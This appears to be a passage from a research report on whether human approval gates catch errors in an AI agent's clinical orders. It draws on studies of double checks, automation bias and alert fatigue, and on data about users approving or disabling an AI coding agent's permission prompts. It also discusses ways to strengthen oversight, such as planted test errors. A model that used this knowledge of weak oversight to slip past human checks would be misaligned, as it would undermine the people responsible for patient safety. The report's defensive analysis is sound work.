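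The rule is not yet law. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones. The final HIPAA rule that HHS published in November 2026 changes the separate Privacy Rule. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) reports that July 2027 was still the forecast for the Security Rule. Under the proposal, hospitals would have 240 days from publication to comply, which means early 2028 even if HHS keeps to its new date.

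The multi-factor authentication requirement has a fair chance of surviving in some form. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) says that the more than 4,700 public comments showed broad support for it, but also complaints about cost, rigidity and the short deadline. The association asks for at least 18 months, because applying multi-factor authentication everywhere could mean overhauling or replacing some equipment. It has an interest in more time, since it represents companies that make record systems and would have to do some of the work.

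The proposed requirement applies to system access, so a hospital could meet it by asking the prescriber for two factors at log-in. The hospital would still have to decide for itself whether to ask for them again when he approves the heparin.

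## Do two approvers make two independent checks?

Suppose the hospital has dealt with shared credentials, and the prescriber and the nurse each approve the heparin order with their own fingerprint. The nurse's check adds protection when she notices something the prescriber missed. Evidence on how often that happens comes from studies of nurses checking medicines and of laboratory volunteers watching simulated machines. Neither group was approving an AI agent's orders, so the results can only suggest what might happen when people do.

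### What a second check could add

Suppose each approver catches a share p of wrong orders and misses the rest, 1 − p. If the nurse is no more likely to miss an error when the prescriber has missed it too, the chance that both miss it is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The pair therefore catches

1 − (1 − p)².

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a person who catches 70% of errors. Two such people would catch 91%, and three would catch 97.3%.

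"Independent" has two meanings here. In a hospital, an independent double check means that two people check the same thing separately, without seeing or hearing each other's result. The formula also assumes that the two people's misses are unrelated. Suppose that of 100 wrong orders, 66 look wrong to everybody and 34 look right to everybody. Each approver catches the same 66, so the pair also catches only 66, even if they check separately. A hospital can therefore enforce the procedure and still catch few extra errors by adding a second person.

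### A trial with planted errors

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Westbrook and her colleagues ran with 82 nurses from two Australian children's hospitals. The trial is probably the best evidence on how much an independent double check adds. The nurses worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair prepared and gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors that gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one across 1,160 doses.

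Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. If their misses had been unrelated, the formula predicts

1 − (1 − 0.663)² = 88.6%.

The second nurse therefore added about half of what she could have. This comparison assumes that an error counted as caught if either nurse noticed it, which is also how a gate would work. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each group, assuming both members of a pair are equally experienced.

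| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Predicted from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, but early-career nurses gained nothing from the second check. Their drop from 73.0% to 67.0% could be chance, but the trial's margins of error make a rise to anywhere near the predicted 92.7% very unlikely. This is a concern for any hospital that lets any two qualified people approve heparin, because both may be quite new on a night shift.

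An independent double check added an average of 4.96 minutes per set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Errors were also far more common in the simulation than they would be in a hospital, with more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses. Cymek cites research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so both detection rates might well be lower in a real approval step.

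Shared credentials would reduce the benefit further. Suppose that one person enters both approvals for 30% of orders, an invented figure, and that the trial's rates apply to the gate. The gate would then catch

0.7 × 77.7% + 0.3 × 66.3% = 74.3%

of wrong orders. This is arithmetic and not a finding. It is also optimistic, since someone who borrows a colleague's credential to save time may not check as carefully as a nurse in a trial. The loss is only 3.4 percentage points because the second check was adding only 11.4 points in the first place.

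### What nurses do on the ward

Westbrook and her colleagues had earlier watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and included a flow chart showing how to do it. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%. For 92.5% they did a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

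Where policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did one and 71 when they didn't. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study cannot show whether independent checks work on a ward, because nurses almost never did them.

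For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. The second check did seem to help, with 29 errors per 100 doses compared with 37 per 100 without one. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask. Perhaps nurses who ask already have a particular doubt, so their colleague knows where to look, but this is a guess. The medicines in this group were also generally less risky. However, a gate that requires two approvals for every heparin order is much more like the compulsory checks, which showed no clear benefit.

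Hospital policies in England often require independent checks without explaining them. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined policies from 82 trusts, which run England's public hospitals. Of these, 52 required double checks to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that nurses probably ask a colleague "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?".

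*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. Similarly, the gate's log does not show whether the two approvers checked independently.

Other studies do little to settle whether double checks work in practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double checks affected patient harm. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed research from other industries, such as aviation and chemical processing, and found no improvement in error detection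 when two people checked instead of one.

### Less effort when two people share a task

One reason for these results is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when responsibility for it is shared. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check the dose after her may look a little less carefully, perhaps without noticing. Westbrook reports that individual nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to catch a planted error when working in pairs than when checking alone. The two nurses in a pair together still caught more errors than one nurse alone.

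The effect was stronger in early-career nurses, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. But loafing does not seem to be the whole explanation. If nurses who catch 73% of errors alone each catch 58% when paired, a pair whose misses were unrelated would catch about 82%. Early-career nurses caught 67% in double checks, so on this rough calculation the two nurses must also have tended to miss the same errors.

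Laboratory experiments can measure loafing more directly. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant where a computer made 144 decisions. Participants could check each decision by opening the underlying readings, such as temperature and pressure. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. People with a partner averaged 85 each, and each pair together covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 could have been due to chance, so doubling the number of people produced no clear gain.

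The participants in that experiment knew that only the team's result would count. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that tested whether this mattered. People who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected no individual feedback individually found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone did, and their pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected feedback afterwards on their own performance monitored about as closely as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

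A gate already records who approved each order, but approvers cannot get useful feedback unless somebody finds out which orders were wrong. Airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners examine. A hospital could similarly insert wrong orders for fictitious patients, which the software would never release, and privately tell each approver which ones they missed. The experiments suggest keeping the results individual, since a score for the pair might bring the loafing back.

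It also matters whether the second person can see the first person's decision. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, volunteers searched simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. Those who worked alone found 40% of the targets. Others believed they were in a two-person team but could not see a partner's results. They worked just as hard as those who worked alone, and when Cymek combined their results into teams, the teams found 71%. The formula predicts about 64% for two people who each find 40%. The teams exceeded this because their members individually found slightly more than 40%, although that difference may be due to chance. Two people can therefore provide something close to two independent checks under favourable conditions.

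When second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, they spent less time searching, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors, and the teams still beat people working alone. Cymek summarises an earlier pair of experiments in simulated chemical production that showed a larger drop in effort. People who received the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked far less, whereas people who received no ratings did not reduce their effort. She also describes a document-checking experiment which suggests that a partner's reputation matters too. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A nurse who approves after a respected consultant is in much the same position as that second reader.

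These results support hiding the prescriber's decision from the nurse until she has made her own. The software would also have to send the order to both of them at the same time. If it waits for the prescriber's approval before contacting the nurse, she will know from the request that he approved the order.

Adding a third approver is less attractive than the formula suggests. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who supposed that each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable. More checkers also raise more false alarms. In the mammogram experiment with hidden results, teams wrongly marked an average of 3.0 places across 320 images, compared with 1.6 for a single person. At a gate where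 either approver can refuse, false alarms delay care that was correctly ordered.

### Two people and one machine

Approvers checking a machine's proposal may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes or to miss what it fails to report. If both approvers rely on the agent in this way, the nurse will often miss errors that the prescriber let through.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, tested whether a second person helps catch an automated aid's mistakes. Skitka had 144 students fly a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. The aid announced events and told them what to do. It failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by looking at another part of the screen. On average,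 they missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

The two crew members worked on the same flight at the same time, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve, so this was not an independent double check. Skitka did not measure how closely each person monitored the instruments, so the study cannot separate loafing from trust in the aid. The result is still worrying for a gate, because a busy nurse and a busy prescriber looking at the same proposal have much in common with those crews.

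Skitka also tried three remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect, and telling students that they must verify instructions made no clear difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids was the only remedy that helped. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events the aid failed to report.

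Even if the hospital hides the prescriber's decision from the nurse, both of them still see the agent's. When a nurse holds up a syringe and says it contains five units of insulin, she primes her colleague to expect that dose. An order that arrives with "12,320 units" already filled in primes both approvers in the same way, even if they never communicate.

The hospital could avoid this by having at least one approver enter the dose she expects before the software shows her the agent's figure. One of the English policies has a similar rule for human colleagues, under which the second person must do the calculation before confirming the first person's answer. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for working separately. In the simulation, 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains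 on the wrong route, and were more accurate when they checked independently than when they checked together. Entering an expected dose would take longer than pressing "approve", so it makes sense only for a few dangerous drugs.

### The wrong weight again

Even this precaution fails on the heparin order. A nurse who works out the dose herself still starts from the recorded weight of 154 kg, so she will agree with the agent, and so will a prescriber who does the same.

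*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, separates errors that arise in one person's head, such as a slip in multiplication, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label or badly presented information. A second person will rarely make exactly the same slip, so a second check usually finds it. But if the surroundings caused the error, the second person is exposed to the same cause and may make the same mistake.

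If the approvers have no reason to doubt the weight, each one's chance of catching the error, p, is close to zero. The chance that at least one of two approvers catches it, 1 − (1 − p)², is then also close to zero, and a third or fourth approver reading the same record would barely help.

A small trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson et al., 2018), shows how much the kind of error matters. Researchers assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use either single or double checks, and planted errors in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to ISMP, nurses noticed the wrong vial 54% of the time with a single check and every time with a double check. A wrong dose based on the patient's weight was much harder to spot. Two of the 22 pairs using single checks noticed it, as did seven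 of the 21 using double checks. These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the type of error most like the one in the heparin order.

Nurses can check a vial against a prescription by matching the names, but to question a weight they have to judge whether the number makes sense for the patient. Similarly, participants in the rail experiment were more accurate when they had to match information than when they had to analyse it.

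The best remedy is to give the approvers different sources. The prescriber could compare the weight with older entries in the notes while the nurse asks the patient or uses the scale. Then neither relies entirely on the 154, and each has a realistic chance of finding the mistake. The screen should name these checks. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses using a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, while nurses whose checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers caught 80%. This is far more encouraging than Skitka's result with the word "Verify", probably because the checklist told people what to look at. A gate should therefore include the question "What does the scale show now?" instead of a box labelled "I have verified this order".

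### Which orders need a second approver

Most of the evidence gives hospitals little reason to require a second approver for everything an agent does. ISMP defends double checks but recommends them only for a few tasks where an error would do the most harm and a second person is the best way to find it. It does not recommend them for every high-risk drug, though it names intravenous heparin as one that may qualify. It argues that staff with fewer checks to do have time to do them properly. The hospital should first decide what each check is meant to catch, because another safeguard may work better. For instance, a barcode scanner is more reliable than a second nurse at confirming that the drug and patient match the order.

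ISMP says that independent double checks can catch up to 95% of errors, a figure that comes from studies of medicines prepared or dispensed by pharmacies. At that rate, a double check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The other detection rates that ISMP lists for double checks range from 15% to 100%. A hospital that assumed 95% for its heparin gate would be relying on a figure measured in a quite different task.

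ISMP's supporters can fairly reply that researchers have mostly studied the wrong kind of double check. According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, only two of the 13 studies in the 2019 review looked at double checks limited to the most dangerous medicines. The other results might reflect checks that staff had to do too often. That explanation is plausible, but selective checking is still largely untested.

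Westbrook concludes instead that hospitals should stop making double checks compulsory. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is reassuring about everyday safety, but one unit could easily go 40 months without the kind of rare, severe overdose that a heparin gate is meant to stop.

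A large British programme is testing whether hospitals can do without most double checks. The five-year project began in January 2025 and will end with a randomised trial comparing groups of wards (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues). *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes the preliminary study, in which six clinical services at three hospital trusts will stop requiring a second electronic signature for many medicines. One nurse will normally check these medicines alone. Newly qualified and temporary staff can ask for a "supported single check", in which a colleague helps with one difficulty, such as a complicated calculation, while the first nurse remains responsible for the whole check.

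This small study will mainly show whether wards can make the change and researchers can measure the results. It excludes cancer wards, which have their own checking procedures. The later trial should give much better evidence on whether patients are safer with one careful check or two ordinary ones, though people rather than an AI will still order the medicines.

A supported single check could also work at an authorisation gate. One named prescriber would be responsible for the heparin order, and the software would prompt a nurse to enter only the patient's weight on the scale today. She would do this without seeing the agent's proposal, and the software would block the order if her figure differed too much from the 154 in the record. Nobody has tested this design, but it would give the nurse a task that the prescriber is not already doing and a source of information that the agent did not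 use.

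## Fatigue, workload and repeated approvals

A nurse who is asked to read the scale before approving heparin may not do it on the thirtieth order of the night. "Fatigue" can refer to several different reasons for this. She may be tired after eleven hours of work. She may have habituated to the request, which means that she responds to it less because she has seen it so often. Or she may be alert but have four other patients waiting. These problems need different remedies, because sleep does not fix a prompt that is nearly always pointless, and a better prompt does not give her more time.

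Most of the evidence comes from warnings in prescribing software and from programmers who supervise AI coding agents. It shows what could go wrong at a clinical authorisation step, but not how often it would.

### Tired approvers

Lack of sleep makes lapses of attention more common, and people are usually least alert in the early hours of the morning. When an action needs two approvers on a night shift, both tend to be tired at the same time, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors.

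Trials of shorter shifts to reduce fatigue among trainee doctors have given mixed results. An early American trial in intensive care found fewer serious errors when trainees stopped working shifts of 24 hours or more. Later trials did not show that patients did better under shorter shifts. In one of them, doctors on the shorter shifts made more serious errors, apparently because each doctor had more patients. If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring more staff, approvers may be less tired but have less time for each decision.

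"Decision fatigue" is the separate and more doubtful idea that making many choices in a row wears down a person's ability to make good ones. Some studies of medical records fit this idea. In some of them, doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as a clinic session went on, but they may also have been running late or seeing different patients. The theory relies on laboratory experiments in which people who had just exercised self-control did worse on the next task. When groups of laboratories repeated such experiments with thousands of volunteers, they found an effect close to zero. Approvers may well get worse over a shift, but a hospital should not assume that each decision uses up part of a fixed capacity to decide well.

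### What clinicians do with repeated warnings

Prescribing software shows an alert when, for example, a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by dismissing it and carrying on. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their review is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed, but an earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an even higher rate of 90%.

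Overriding an alert is much like approving an agent's order, because either click lets the work continue. If anything, approving is harder, because the heparin order comes with no warning about the weight, while an alert shows the doctor what might be wrong.

However, a high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped reading alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 medicines and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who read all 382 carefully could still have overridden about 93%. The study selected medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher elsewhere. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes. It is therefore hard to say how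 much harm these overrides cause.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the causes of alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders (to give a vaccine, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they typically received per visit. If a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician who gets three would accept about 14%, and one who gets four about 10%.

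Roughly a quarter of reminders were repeats, shown to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was also associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance. These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for several, including how ill the clinicians' patients were.

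Contrary to what Ancker and colleagues expected, clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, as it should have if clinicians simply get used to whatever they see often. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their annual patient counts also cannot show what happens on a single, unusually busy afternoon. Still, the pattern suggests that prompts lose their effect mainly when many appear close together or when they tell the clinician nothing new.

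A gate can easily produce prompts of that kind. If an approval expires after 15 minutes, or lapses because somebody corrected an unimportant detail, the approvers have to review nearly the same order again. Both safeguards are sensible, but they add repeat prompts about the same patient.

### One wrong order in 200

If 1 in 200 of the agent's orders were wrong (an invented rate), 10,000 approval requests would include 50 errors, and an approver would see 199 sound orders for each bad one.

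People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where volunteers look for targets such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When weapons rarely appear, volunteers stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting one.

Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose something looks odd to the nurse in 70% of wrong orders and 5% of sound ones. The table shows what she would see in 10,000 orders on a ward, and in a simulation where half the orders are wrong.

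| | Ward: 1 in 200 wrong | Simulation: half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that look odd | 35 | 3,500 |
| Sound orders that look odd | about 498 | 250 |
| Share of odd-looking orders that are wrong | 7% | 93% |

In the simulation, her doubts are nearly always justified, so she learns to act on them. On the ward, she would interrupt a busy prescriber unnecessarily about 14 times for every error she found. After a few weeks, most people would start letting mildly odd cases through.

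Pairs of nurses caught 77.7% of errors in the double-check trial. At that rate, approvers would stop 39 of the 50 wrong orders. The trial contained many errors, so 39 is better treated as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

### How people approve an AI agent's actions

The closest thing to a measurement at a real approval gate comes from software development. In manual mode, Anthropic's AI programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone cannot show it, because most of the commands are probably harmless, and even a perfect approver at the heparin gate would approve 99.5% of orders.

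In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If 50 of 10,000 heparin orders were wrong, approvers would stop about seven of them at a 13.6% refusal rate and two or three at 5%.

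There are good reasons not to apply those figures directly to clinical settings. Anthropic published them to justify replacing the user's approval with an automated check that it sells as part of the product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and a nurse signing for a dose of heparin has far more reason to look. The fall from 17% to 5% could come from habituation, boredom or tiredness, and some of it could come from who the testers were, since people who click fastest tend to reach 50 requests soonest. But the command in the test was clearly dangerous, while a weight of 154 kg is only a little surprising and so may be easier to miss.

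Users of Claude Code have also found ways to see fewer approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks already off. Hospital staff who share passwords are often avoiding repeated checks in much the same way. A clinical gate that has an option to "trust" the agent for the rest of a session makes it easy for approvers to avoid them too.

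### Losing the skill to judge

Habituation can wear off after a break, but lost skill takes longer to recover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to step in. A prescriber who has calculated hundreds of heparin doses by hand may sense that 12,320 units is a lot for one bolus, but a colleague who has only ever approved the agent's doses may not.

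The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues collects other people's research, some of it thin, including programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. This difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn it. Loss of skill among clinicians is best treated as a serious possibility, especially for trainees who never learn to write the orders themselves.

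The same paper describes how careless approval could make an agent worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version. If tired approvers accept whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. A hospital can avoid contributing to this risk by withholding its approval log from training unless someone has separately checked that the approved orders were right.

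### The time that careful review takes

An attentive and well-practised approver may still lack time to review a request. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure and badly timed alerts among the causes of alert fatigue. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about resuscitation status because updating it was not a priority at that moment. Interviews cannot measure how much time pressure contributes, but an approval gate could cause the same problem because the AI agent chooses when to request approval.

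The cost is easy to estimate. A proper second check takes about five extra minutes, going by the double-check trial, so 20 gated actions in a shift would take

20 × 5 minutes = 100 minutes.

That is 14% of a 12-hour shift, or twice as much staff time if the check occupies two people. Over 10,000 orders, the checks take about 833 hours. If the second approver catches an additional 11.4% of the 50 wrong orders, as in the trial, the hospital spends about 146 hours for each additional error it stops. That much time might be justified to prevent a bleed in the brain, but clearly not for an acne cream.

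Hospitals often adopt AI agents to save time, so it matters whether an agent still saves time once people review its work properly. Messages to patients offer some evidence. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. They counted what a clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it to arrive at their own reply. In one set of 300 messages, small AI models that a hospital could run itself did poorly without special adaptation. On average, only 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician had written.

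The measure overstates how much clinicians would edit, because they would often send a decent draft even if they would have worded it differently. Nobody timed any clinicians. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, co-author Tim Burdick, a family physician, says his colleagues tell him that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He says that changing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch, and he guesses that clinicians would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30%.

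In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes in diet. The physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant. This is a small change to the text, but the physician had to think about the patient from the beginning to make it, and the draft saved none of that work.

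Records of how clinicians use drafts are only slightly more encouraging. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies went out 6.76% faster, although staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to review. An agent that proposes orders no doctor would have considered would add review work in the same way.

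An order has fewer parts than a letter, so it is quick to edit. The heparin order has only a few fields, so the agent might save the prescriber a minute or two of typing, and checking the weight properly could take longer than that. The agent may still be worthwhile if it notices sooner than anyone else would that a patient needs treatment. But a hospital that reports large time savings from AI ordering should look at how long its approvers spend on each order, because the savings may come from skipped checks.

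### Fewer approvals

Requiring approval for fewer actions saves time and leaves fewer prompts to get used to. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans when asked to approve a whole plan, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate is somewhat encouraging because people may be reading the plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

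*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* reports that clinicians kept overriding most alerts even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number. Which approvals a hospital removes probably matters more than how many. Suppose the hospital stops requiring approval for the 8,000 safest of its 10,000 orders, and the remaining 2,000 contain 40 of the 50 errors. Approvers now see one wrong order in 50 instead of one in 200, but ten wrong orders go out without approval. If approvers were catching 13.6% of errors before, they now need to catch only 17% of the remaining errors to stop as many as before. If they were catching 66.3%, they need to catch 83%. Cutting approvals is therefore likely to help where approvers are already clicking through, but is risky where they are checking well.

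Software can take over part of the checking, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), however long the session had been. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human approval would have helped very little. A hospital could use a much simpler rule that blocks any heparin order whose weight differs sharply from the patient's last recorded weight. The difficulty is that good automation makes the remaining errors even rarer. If a rule stopped 89% of the 50 wrong orders, five or six would remain, or about one in every 1,800 orders that approvers see. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

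### Rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. They also want overseers to regularly do the underlying work without AI, which in a hospital could mean writing some heparin orders by hand. These proposals are plausible but untested for authorising AI actions in clinical settings, and when a ward has only one prescriber on duty at night, there is nobody to share the oversight.

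They also suggest watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. The log already contains this information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start changing their behaviour to meet the measure. A nurse who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave the order open while she does something else.

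Planted test errors are harder to game. The wrong orders for fictitious patients, suggested earlier as a source of feedback, would also make errors less rare. If the hospital adds 200 of them to its 10,000 real orders, approvers see 250 wrong orders in 10,200, or about one in 41. At five minutes each, the planted orders take about 17 hours to check. They also let the hospital measure its own detection rate. If approvers catch 70% of the 200, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. For one approver who saw ten of them, it is about 28 points, far too wide to judge that person's work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed test errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

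Planted orders can test only whether approvers catch errors they could find on the screen. A fictitious patient cannot be weighed, so a nurse who goes to check the weight will immediately discover the test, while one who never leaves her desk may still score well on the other planted errors. To learn whether anyone would catch the wrong weight of 154, the hospital would have to run an unannounced bedside drill, with an actor as the patient and that weight in the record.

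## Can approvers tell a wrong AI proposal from a right one?

A prescriber who is well rested, has time to spare and has seen no other approval requests that day may still approve 12,320 units of heparin if nothing on the screen looks wrong to him, or if he trusts the agent's dose more than his own doubts. AHRQ, the American agency for research on health care quality, warns that human review of AI output relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they are not always. Researchers have recently tested how well doctors review AI output by planting mistakes in it. None of the experiments used an approval gate for drug orders, but they resemble one more closely than the studies of nurses' double checks or simulated flights do.

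### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

The closest thing to a test of human approval for clinical AI output is a study of replies to patient messages. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, so every reply needed one person's approval, as at level A2. Four of the replies contained errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

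| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to find it | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the name of a medicine | Close reading | About 13 of 20 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of current guidance | About 13 of 20 |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Medical judgement | About 13 of 20 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, treated as a stomach bug | Medical judgement | 15 of 20 |

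Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, and the average of two-thirds means that the first three figures must be close to 13. Their similarity is surprising. Some physicians may have seen the typo and left it because a patient would probably understand the message anyway. That reason can't explain missing the error about ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. The child had textbook signs of it, and the draft contained general remarks about stomach viruses.

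Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per draft, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would wrongly count those four reviews as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error.

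Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so the study cannot show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without an AI draft. With only twenty physicians and four errors, the percentages are also imprecise. Clinicians may be more careful in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. But a doctor who dislikes a draft reply can ignore it and write another, whereas an approver has to accept or refuse the heparin order before the patient gets treated.

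### Wrong advice and trained doctors

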